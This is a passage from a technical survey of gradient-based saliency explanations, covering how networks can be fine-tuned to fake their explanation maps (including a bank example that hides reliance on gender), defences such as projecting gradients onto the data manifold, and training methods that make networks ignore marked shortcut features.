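$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\;\le\;\frac{d}{D}.$$

Training, validation and test data all lie on $S$, so the two classifiers have the same accuracy on all of them.

The proof starts near one point of the manifold. Choose coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ that run along $S$ and $v_1,\dots,v_{D-d}$ that lead away from it, with every $v_j$ equal to zero on $S$. Then define

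$$\tilde g(u,v)=g(u,0)+\sum_{j=1}^{D-d}h^t_{d+j}(u)\,v_j .$$

On the manifold the sum is zero, so $\tilde g=g$ and the derivatives along the manifold stay the same. But the derivative with respect to each $v_j$ is now the corresponding entry of the target. A weighted sum, with smooth weights that add up to 1, combines the functions for different parts of the manifold into one. All these functions agree on $S$, so combining them changes neither the values nor the gradients there.

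The only errors left are in the $d$ components along the manifold. Anders and colleagues scale the maps so that no component exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. Corresponding components of two maps then differ by at most 1, so the squared errors sum to at most $d$, and their average over all $D$ components is at most $d/D$.

The bound is much stricter for ImageNet than for MNIST. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, out of 150,528 input components, so $d/D$ is at most 0.0003. For MNIST, Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions out of 784, which gives 0.038. If a target gives 5% of pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest zero, even a blank map has a mean squared error of only 0.0125, which is within the bound for MNIST. The bound is a worst case, so the actual error can be much smaller.

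Unlike narrow bumps around training points, this construction changes the gradient at every point on the manifold, including the test images, without requiring sharp curvature. But it cannot change the gradient's component along the manifold. A network that agrees with the original on all of $S$ can therefore have zero gradient throughout $S$ only if the original's output does not vary along $S$.

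### Manipulated networks in practice

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, not that training can find it. Anders and colleagues therefore fine-tuned networks to minimise

$$\sum_i\|g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\|^2+\gamma\sum_i\|h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\|^2$$

over the training images, where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the new network's map. The first term keeps the outputs close to those of the original network, and the second pulls every map towards the same picture of the number 42. Here $g$ stands for the scores before the softmax, so an ordinary softmax shift would raise the first term.

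The experiments used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and VGG16 for CIFAR-10. On test images, the structural similarity between the maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The paper reports a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent, but this describes only MNIST and FashionMNIST, where accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the type of map.

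The networks' probabilities also agreed less closely on CIFAR-10. When the target was for the plain gradient, the mean squared difference between them was 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on FashionMNIST. The experiment therefore approximates the theorem, which requires exact agreement.

One manipulated network could produce misleading explanations from the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients at the same time. The facades of Wang and colleagues had mostly failed to manipulate integrated gradients, so this result suggests that the changed slopes extend well away from the data.

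*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) repeats the manipulation with a target in the top left corner of each image. Accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable, although the training had targeted only the input gradient. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input is therefore not a dependable defence, even though SmoothGrad was hard to fool in the experiment by Heo and colleagues.

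### A bank that hides discrimination

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank's loan classifier. It uses gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the gradient of the logit shows that gender matters more than income.

The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every applicant therefore satisfies

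$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}=0 .$$

The bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the logit without changing a single decision. If it adds 1,000 times this expression, the logit becomes

$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+400.1\,x_{\text{income}}-1000\,x_{\text{taxes}} .$$

The gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes has changed from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender's share of the sum of the entries' absolute values has fallen from 90% to less than 0.1%, but changing an applicant's gender from −1 to 1 still raises the logit by 1.8.

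The other two entries nearly cancel for real applicants. If income rises by 0.01, taxes rise by 0.004, so the income change adds 4.001 to the logit and the tax change subtracts 4. The net gain of 0.001 is the same as with the original classifier.

However, the new gradient correctly describes how the new network responds to its inputs. Raising taxes by 0.01 with income fixed had no effect on the original logit but lowers the new one by 10, enough to cut a 70% probability of approval to about 0.01%. The map is misleading because no real applicant can have those taxes with that income, so this response never affects a decision.

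That could change if the tax rate did. At a rate of 0.41, an applicant with an income of 0.5 would pay 0.205 instead of 0.2, and the new logit would be 5 lower. Even an error of 0.001 in the recorded taxes moves the logit by 1. The hidden sensitivity is harmless only as long as the data stay exactly on the manifold.

### Which perturbations count as behaviour

A claim that a network's behaviour is unchanged must therefore specify the kind of perturbation as well as its size. The bank's two classifiers behave identically under changes that keep an applicant on the manifold, but very differently if taxes and income can vary independently. Because the earlier definition of superficial satisfaction covers perturbations in every direction, the second classifier does not meet it.

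Which perturbations to consider depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether the bank treats women and men with the same income differently needs perturbations that stay on the data manifold. Someone defending an image classifier must also consider perturbations that leave it, because attackers can change pixels in any way within the size limit.

Using finite perturbations is not enough to avoid the problem. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two popular methods that explain a prediction by changing features and observing the output. LIME, as tested, adds random noise to each feature, and SHAP replaces some features with typical values. Both often produce combinations that do not occur in real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such combinations and built a classifier of the form

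$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On data about criminal defendants, $f$ used only race, while $\psi$ used features unrelated to race. In the reported results, neither method flagged race as important for any test case.

As a remedy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes querying the classifier only on the data manifold. Another option is to test the explanation itself. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates the attack by Slack and colleagues and finds that a score called AXE always rates the correct explanation above the manipulated ones.

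### Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data manifold. Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same derivatives along it, so their projected saliency maps are identical.

In the bank's case, the direction away from the data is $\hat w=(0,\,0.4,\,-1)$. Projection subtracts the part of the gradient $w$ that points in this direction:

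$$Pw=w-\frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\|\hat w\|^2}\,\hat w .$$

For the original classifier, $w\cdot\hat w=0.04$ and $\|\hat w\|^2=1.16$. The projected gradient is about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). The manipulated classifier has the same projected gradient, so gender is again the most important feature.

The projected gradient is also the shortest that any linear classifier can have if it agrees with the original on the data. A penalty on gradient size would therefore favour it over the manipulated gradient. The penalty would reduce the classifier's response to impossible combinations of income and taxes without changing its decisions about real applicants.

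Projection cannot show how much of the effect comes from income and how much from taxes, because the two always vary together in the data. The original classifier did not use taxes, but its projected gradient gives them some weight. The split also depends on the units. If the bank recorded taxes in units ten times smaller, so that the tax figures were 4 times the income figures, the projected gradient would be about (0.9, 0.006, 0.024), and taxes would seem to matter more than income.

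For images, the directions along the manifold have to be estimated. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This did not work on CIFAR-10, because the nearest neighbours often showed something quite different, so they trained an autoencoder for each class instead. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to the code move the reconstruction roughly along the manifold, so the derivatives of the reconstruction give the directions. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expected ImageNet to be difficult and to need a lot of computation.

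The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, which suggests that the manipulation had mainly changed the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. Anders and colleagues also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly, but this was much less successful, even after they more than doubled the weight of the map term.

Still, projected maps are guaranteed to match only if the networks agree exactly on the whole manifold, which no test on a finite set of images can establish. A small, fast ripple in a network's output along the manifold would barely change the output but could change the projected gradient a great deal. Errors in the estimated tangent directions also leave part of the perpendicular gradient in the projected map.

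### How well real data fit the manifold assumption

Estimates of a dataset's dimension vary widely. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the images of the digit 1 in MNIST, which researchers believe have 8 to 11 dimensions. Seven gave between 8 and 15, but one gave 85. Since each image has 784 pixels, the resulting estimates of $d/D$ range from 0.01 to 0.11.

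Images may also lie on several separate manifolds. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown, Caterini and colleagues reasoned that many common image generators cannot represent disconnected data, so training a separate generator for each class should help if the classes are disconnected. With the same total compute, this clearly improved results on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 but worsened them on CIFAR-100, possibly because each class has few images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues also found that the estimated dimension differs between classes on most datasets. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites these results in support of several manifolds.

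The theorem needs little change if the data lie on several manifolds. The construction works near one point at a time, so it can handle each manifold separately if they do not touch, with $d$ as the largest of their dimensions. Noise is a more serious problem. If real images lie near the manifold rather than on it, a steep slope away from it changes the outputs on real data, which limits how large the manipulated gradient can be.

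The assumption seems to fail for language models. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors that represent words and word fragments in GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. If these vectors lie on a smooth manifold of low curvature, the number within a given distance of any one of them should grow regularly with that distance. In all four models, the growth was irregular around many vectors. As the facade networks showed, this does not make language models safer from manipulation.

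### Whether ordinary training leaves gradients off the manifold

Anders and colleagues argue that training does not determine the component of the gradient perpendicular to the data, so that component is essentially random. For the bank's linear classifier, ordinary gradient descent changes the weights only by multiples of the applicants' data, all of which are perpendicular to $\hat w$. The weights' component along $\hat w$ therefore keeps its initial value, so small initial weights would not produce a component as large as the bank's by accident.

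A deep network's gradient can have a large component perpendicular to the data manifold without any manipulation. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this on generated digit images, which lie on an exactly known 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions. They computed the ratio of the length of the gradient's projection onto the manifold's tangent space to the length of the whole gradient. The ratio would be about 0.1 for a random vector. It was 0.31 on average for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. A ratio of 0.31 means that about nine tenths of the gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the manifold.

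During ordinary training, the score rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also constructed a task on which they proved that an idealised, very wide network makes no test errors even though its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold for nearly half of the inputs.

A gradient along the data manifold is not necessarily a good explanation, since a random direction along the manifold would also look structured but have nothing to do with the network. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) links readable gradients to robustness against perturbations that leave the manifold.

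### Later attacks and defences

The same freedom allows someone to manipulate feature visualization, which starts from noise and follows the gradient to an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues fine-tuned networks so that this search ends at a picture of their choice. They trained the gradient to point towards a target $q^t$ at points $q$ along the route,

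$$\big\|\nabla f(q)-\gamma\,(q^t-q)\big\|^2 ,$$

and added a second term to preserve the network's activations on real images. In some networks they fixed the unit's values along the route instead of its gradient. Either way, the condition covers a whole region away from the data, so the network really does behave differently there.

One manipulation made the visualization of a ResNet-50's wolf spider unit look like a Dalmatian. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Larger networks were easier to manipulate without losing much accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the loss ranged from 51 percentage points in the smallest network to about 2 in the largest.

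Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking which real images activate the unit most strongly. For the wolf spider unit, the nine strongest images stayed largely consistent after the manipulation, although the strongest was now an image of a Dalmatian. This check works because the attack has to preserve behaviour on real data.

Other defences change how the map is computed. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) adapts integrated gradients to the data manifold and reports better resistance to attacks, but warns that new attacks could target the method. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compute Grad-CAM from the difference between one logit and the average of the others, which a softmax shift cannot affect, and report that the method resists a newer version of location fooling. But the theorem of Anders and colleagues applies to the input gradient of any smooth output, including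 a difference between logits, so taking differences does not by itself stop networks that agree on the data from differing away from it.

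## Training a network to ignore or attend to marked features

Most people who train a network to match a saliency map want the network's predictions to depend on the right features. If a network ignores a marked feature, changing that feature by a finite amount should not change the network's answer.

### The decoy experiment

Ross and colleagues combine their mask penalty with a small penalty on the size of the weights. They considered altering the masked features during training instead of using the mask penalty, but this would require choosing a sensible alteration for each kind of data. They also decided against deleting the features, because an expert's mask may be imprecise.

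With two classes, the gradient they penalise is

$$\nabla_x(\log p_1+\log p_2)=(1-2p_1)\,\nabla_x(z_1-z_2).$$

Unlike the gradient of the loss, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. But with two classes, it vanishes when each has a probability of one half, so a network can lower the penalty by becoming less confident in all its predictions.

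For their main test, Ross and colleagues added a 4-by-4-pixel grey square to a random corner of each MNIST digit. In the training images, the square's brightness was $255-25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a network could identify the digit from the square alone. In the test images, the brightness was random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same architecture on ordinary MNIST. When a mask covered the square in every training image, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

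Randomising the square is a finite change to the masked features, so this recovery shows that the network's behaviour changed. The penalty did not guarantee this. The squares had only ten brightness levels in training, spaced 25 units apart, so a function that was flat around each level could have read the digit from the square with zero slope at every training image. Training did not produce such a function.

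Another test combined flower and tumour measurements so that either set could predict the class. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with the flower measurements masked was almost equally accurate with and without them.

### A boundary that bends between training points

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that such penalties work only if the network is also very smooth. In their example, a network separates two classes of points on a plane and should ignore the vertical coordinate, so training penalises the vertical component of its gradient. Without a penalty on the weights, the decision boundary was almost vertical at every training point but bent between them, so moving a point vertically could carry it across the boundary. A strong weight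 penalty straightened the boundary.

The function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-0.3\,\big(1-\cos 2\pi x_2\big)$$

behaves in the same way if all the training points lie at whole-number heights. Its vertical slope is zero at each of them. At $(0.4,\,0)$ the output is 0.4, but at $(0.4,\,0.5)$ it is −0.2, so a classifier that uses its sign changes its answer. Unlike a narrow bump around each training point, this function needs no feature sharper than the gaps between the points.

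Heo and colleagues' first theorem replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth functions to data. Its length scales set how far an input must move before the output can change much. They require the fitted function to have zero slope in the second coordinate at every training point, and derive

$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).$$

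Here $\alpha/\beta$ is the prior mean of the inverse squared length scale, and $\Theta$ omits constant factors. The response to the second coordinate is proportional to $\alpha/\beta$, so suppressing that response requires long length scales, and therefore strong smoothing. In a neural network, a weight penalty smooths the response to useful features as well.

The theorem cannot hold as a literal minimum for every dataset, because if all the labels are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and does not respond to anything. The proof also relies on an approximation for small $\delta$. The result is more convincing as a description of how the response scales with smoothness. Heo and colleagues' bound for two-layer ReLU networks is consistent with this, since it grows with the size of the weights.

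Their second theorem covers training on perturbed inputs:

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest output and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest deviation in the second coordinate. $C$ is the greatest distance, along that coordinate, from any input to the nearest one where training achieved a low loss. Better training on perturbed inputs makes $C$ smaller, so the limit can be low without strong smoothing.

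### Training on finite changes of the masked features

Heo and colleagues therefore train the network to give the right answer while the masked features change:

$$L(x,y)+\mu\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+m\odot\delta,\,y),$$

where $m$ is 1 for masked components and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term. They tried three ways of approximating the maximum. One adds random noise to the masked features, and another searches for the worst change with PGD.

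The third method, interval-bound training, starts with a range of values for each masked feature and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each logit could take. It then trains on the bottom of the range for the correct class and the top of the range for every other class. The resulting loss is never below the true worst-case loss, but it can be far above it because the ranges widen from layer to layer. Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks.

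They also made the decoy task harder, because all the methods had done equally well on an earlier version. Half of each image is now a block of colour, and the two halves swap places at random. The colour reveals the digit in the training images but belongs to a different digit in the test images.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. The groups are the digits in the decoy task, the two classes for the leaves, and the combinations of diagnosis and coloured patch for the skin lesions.

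| Training | Decoy, average | Decoy, worst group | Leaves, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

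On the training images of the decoy task, the median length of the gradient on masked pixels was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval-bound training, almost 3,000 times as large. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same for both methods, so the size of the masked gradient did not predict how the networks responded when the colour changed.

The penalty did change behaviour, though, raising worst-group accuracy from 10.5% to 46.2%, so this is not a clean case of superficial satisfaction. It also shrank the gradient on the digit. The median ratio of masked to unmasked gradient length was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with interval bounds, which implies a typical gradient on the digit of about 0.009 with the penalty and 134 with interval bounds. Relative to its sensitivity to the digit, the gradient-regularized network was about five times as sensitive to the colour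 as the network trained with interval bounds. Its masked gradient may therefore be tiny partly because the penalty flattened the whole function, which need not change any prediction. But the ratio did not predict accuracy well either.

Heo and colleagues think the gradient penalty fails because it over-smooths the network, while interval-bound training keeps the response to the digit but fails because it leaves too much response to the colour. They report that the combined network did well on both gradient measures. The gradient penalty's poor result on its own does not seem to be due to a low weight, since worst-group accuracy stayed between 30% and 37% in a separate test that raised the weight from 20 to 1,000. Penalising integrated gradients did even worse, at 17.6%.

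Training on perturbations has a weakness of its own when many features are masked. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has $D$ masked features, each equal to the label, and one useful feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the masked features gives the weights

$$w_{\text{masked}}=\frac{1}{D+K},\qquad w_{\text{useful}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.$$

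With $K=10$, the useful feature's weight is 0.91 if there is one masked feature and 0.01 if there are a thousand. The noise differs from feature to feature, so it averages out, and the masked features together still predict the label reliably. PGD and interval bounds avoid this problem because they can move all the masked features in the same direction. But PGD must search a much larger space and may miss the worst change.

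### Leaves and skin lesions

In the leaf task, a network must tell healthy leaves from infected ones without using the background, which shows the nutrient solution the leaves lie in. Heo and colleagues masked the background in training and replaced it with a constant colour in testing. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points, and PGD training raised it by 24.

A further test kept the background but added noise to it. At a standard deviation of 1, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% with the gradient penalty alone and 67.2% with the penalty and PGD together. At a standard deviation of 30, it fell to 34.8% with the penalty alone and 50.8% with both. This pattern is consistent with the penalty controlling the network's response close to each image but not far from it. The penalty alone still helped at the higher noise level, since an ordinary network's accuracy was 43.5% at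 a standard deviation of 1 and 22.0% at 30.

In the skin-lesion images, the shortcut is a coloured patch that appears next to about half of the harmless lesions and never next to the cancerous ones. The gains here were smaller. The gradient penalty beat ordinary training by four points, but its result had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs, so the lead is weak evidence that the penalty helped.

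Heo and colleagues also painted over the patch in images of harmless lesions and measured how often the networks still recognised them as harmless. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after PGD training, from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval-bound training, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after training with both interval bounds and the gradient penalty. The results varied widely between runs, but even training on finite changes seems to have left the networks partly dependent on the patch.

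### Keeping the gradient small over a region

A penalty can also act on the gradient at a finite distance from the data. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest masked gradient anywhere in a region around each training input:

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

If the masked gradient has length at most $b$ throughout the region, then changing the masked features by a distance $r$ within it changes the output by at most $br$, which follows from integrating the gradient along the path. Ghitu and colleagues give a longer argument in which a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature. The guarantee does not need that step, which is wrong in general because the slope of $\sin(mx)/m$ never exceeds 1 but its curvature reaches $m$.

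They approximate the maximum by random sampling, a gradient-based search, or interval bounds on the gradient. With the small grey squares of the original decoy task, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% for the penalty applied only at the training points, 88.1% for Heo and colleagues' combination with interval bounds, and 94.7% for interval bounds on the gradient. On the leaves, the corresponding figures were 64.8% (with a standard deviation of 21 points), 76.0% and 82.3%.

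A small masked gradient can also mislead on the skin-lesion data. Ghitu and colleagues computed how much the masked gradient could vary within the region. The value was 0.0017 for the ordinary gradient penalty and 0.4 or more for every other method. But the network trained with the ordinary penalty had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch, and its worst-group accuracy was only 63.0%. Sampling gradients at random points in the region gave 78.2%.

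### When the content of the map makes no difference

In visual question answering, a network answers questions about a picture. It can often do well without using the picture, because some answers are much more common than others for a given type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by giving the training and test questions different distributions of answers. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained the network's gradients to be larger on image regions that people consider relevant, and this improved test accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

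*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with maps that either marked the irrelevant regions as important or assigned importance at random. The table gives accuracy (%) on the test questions, averaged over five runs.

| Maps used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
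| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Differences between the four kinds of map were not statistically significant. Networks trained on relevant maps and those trained on other maps were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the training worked by reducing the network's reliance on common answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and testing, it lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. A network trained with a penalty that used no maps, and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2.

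This failure differs from superficial satisfaction because the networks' behaviour did change, but for a reason unrelated to the maps, and the maps were only partly corrected. For 70% of the correct answers after HINT training on relevant regions, and 80% after SCR, the region with the highest sensitivity was still not among the three most relevant ones. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a saliency penalty works, unless training with uninformative maps fails to produce a similar gain.

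Two later papers defend the general approach. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are unfair because networks often don't receive the information they are supposed to attend to. In its experiments on another dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant visual information.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, found improvements of up to 4.7 points on questions from a shifted distribution, which random maps did not reproduce. Besides supervising gradients, their method trains the network to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions and to be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones. They found that agreement with human maps was associated with higher accuracy only when the network's maps were also faithful, meaning they correctly showed what the network relied on.

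Ying and colleagues also tested whether a network's responses to replaced features predict its accuracy on shifted data. They measured, for instance, how stable its answers were when unimportant regions changed. These scores were no better than ordinary accuracy at predicting accuracy on shifted data. Changing marked features shows whether a network uses them, but the network may also fail on shifted data for other reasons.

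### Breaking the shortcut at test time

A more direct check is to build a shortcut into the training data and reverse it in the test data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, did this with chest X-rays from two hospitals. In training, 90% of the images showing an enlarged heart came from one hospital and 90% of those without came from the other. In testing, they swapped the hospitals. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and the overlap between the network's saliency map and the relevant area.

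An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.70 and an overlap of 0.40. The mask penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered these to 0.57 and 0.38, while a variant that penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits raised them to 0.74 and 0.57. Training on images with the pixels outside the relevant area shuffled gave the highest AUC, 0.77, but an overlap of only 0.38.

The mismatch between overlap and AUC was greater in a pneumonia task, where the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The penalty on the logit difference gave the best overlap, 0.17 against 0.10 for an ordinary network, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. A method that trains the network to have the same internal activations with and without a shuffled background reached an AUC of 0.68, with an overlap of 0.08. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind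 of failure, though they caution that they tested only small datasets with large shifts.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used synthetic images to examine the network's behaviour separately from its maps. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that depended on the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. They tested the networks on images with random shortcuts, images with only the clothing, and images with only the shortcut.

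Penalties on the saliency map increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with randomised shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images showing only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the clothing. This method helped most with the squares and backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing, and the map penalties were more competitive there. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the randomised test images, so the gains are probably overestimated for every method.

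Gradient penalties have done better on a network's internal activations than on its input pixels. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to tell land birds from waterbirds when every land bird in the training data appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The labels therefore didn't determine whether the classifier should use the bird or the background. The researchers gave it images of 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, averaged the difference in its internal activations between the two backgrounds, and penalised the output's dependence on that direction. Some versions of the penalty used the gradient along the direction. Another made a finite change, replacing the image's position along the direction with that of a different image.

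In the test, every bird appeared on both backgrounds. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while the penalties at the last layer, including the purely local ones, gave 93% to 97.7%. At an earlier layer, the finite swap did best (93.8%) and the gradient multiplied by the position did worst (85.9%). A plausible reason for the small gap is that the penalty has only one direction to control and few layers come after the penalized layer. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient and the finite swap measure the same thing.

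A network could still satisfy the gradient condition while using the background. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the output stopped depending on that direction, but the earlier layers began to encode the background along a different one. They therefore recalculated the direction during training, and updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

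## Gradients that look meaningful and networks that are robust

A mask specifies which pixels a network should use. Some researchers have set a looser target, which is that people should recognise features of the class in the input gradient. Gradients with this property are usually called perceptually aligned gradients. Adversarially trained networks tend to have them and ordinary networks do not, which suggests that a network whose gradients look meaningful is probably robust. This converse does not follow logically, but it might still hold for the networks that training produces.

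Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term covers more than one observation. It can mean that the gradient at a single image highlights relevant features, or that following the gradient for many steps turns one image into a picture of another class. The first concerns infinitesimal changes to the image and the second very large ones, while robustness depends on the perturbations in between.

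### From robustness to recognisable gradients

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether perceptually aligned gradients are specific to adversarial training. They applied randomized smoothing to an ImageNet network. Starting from a photograph, they searched within a Euclidean distance of 40 for the image with the highest score for a chosen class. Spread evenly, that distance allows a change of about 26/255 per component, compared with 4/255 in a typical robustness test. The photograph took on features of the chosen class with the smoothed network, as it did with an adversarially trained one, but only became grainier with an ordinary network. Heavier smoothing tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts.

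Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a related pattern in their Swin transformers by correlating the saliency map with the strength of the image's edges, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary network and 0.56 for both the gradient-regularized and the adversarially trained networks.

More recent work also finds the link, though it looks weak under a stricter measure. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct private training data, and reports that the gradients used in these attacks generally look more recognisable in more robust networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The two sets of directions overlapped no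 more than chance for ordinary networks, and only slightly more than chance for the most robust ones. A gradient can evidently look meaningful to a person while having little to do with the statistics of natural images.

Robust networks are now a common source of usable gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses these gradients to define distances between images, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses them to steer images towards a class. The second paper argues that adversarial training makes gradients hard to manipulate, because the attack used in training depends on them. This is reasonable for the loss-gradient, which PGD follows, but not for the logit-gradients. A softmax shift changes the logit-gradients without changing the loss-gradient or the adversarial training loss, so they are as easy to alter in a robust network as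 in any other.

### Why alignment might bring robustness

A linear classifier shows why the reverse inference is attractive. Suppose it assigns a two-pixel image to class 1 whenever $w\cdot x$ is positive. For the image $(1,\,0.9)$, the weights $(1,1)$ give a score of 1.9 and the weights $(1,-1)$ give 0.1, so both classify it correctly. Changing each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can lower either score by up to $2\epsilon$, so the first classifier withstands changes of up to 0.95 per pixel and the second only up to 0.05. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is $w$, and the more robust classifier's gradient resembles the image.

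For deep networks the connection is looser. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, rely on a theorem from earlier work:

$$\rho(x)\;\le\;\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|}+\frac{C}{\|g\|}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two highest logits, $C$ is a positive constant, and $\rho$ is the linear approximation's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The theorem gives an upper limit on $\rho$, so poor alignment can rule out a large $\rho$, but good alignment does not guarantee one. Even a large $\rho$ does not guarantee robustness to finite perturbations if the network curves sharply.

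*DeepDefense* (2025) has a similar gap. It aligns gradients with features layer by layer and argues that perturbations perpendicular to the input then leave the loss unchanged, but the argument holds only to first order.

### Training for alignment

Ganz and colleagues tested the inference by training for alignment without showing the network any perturbed images. They minimised

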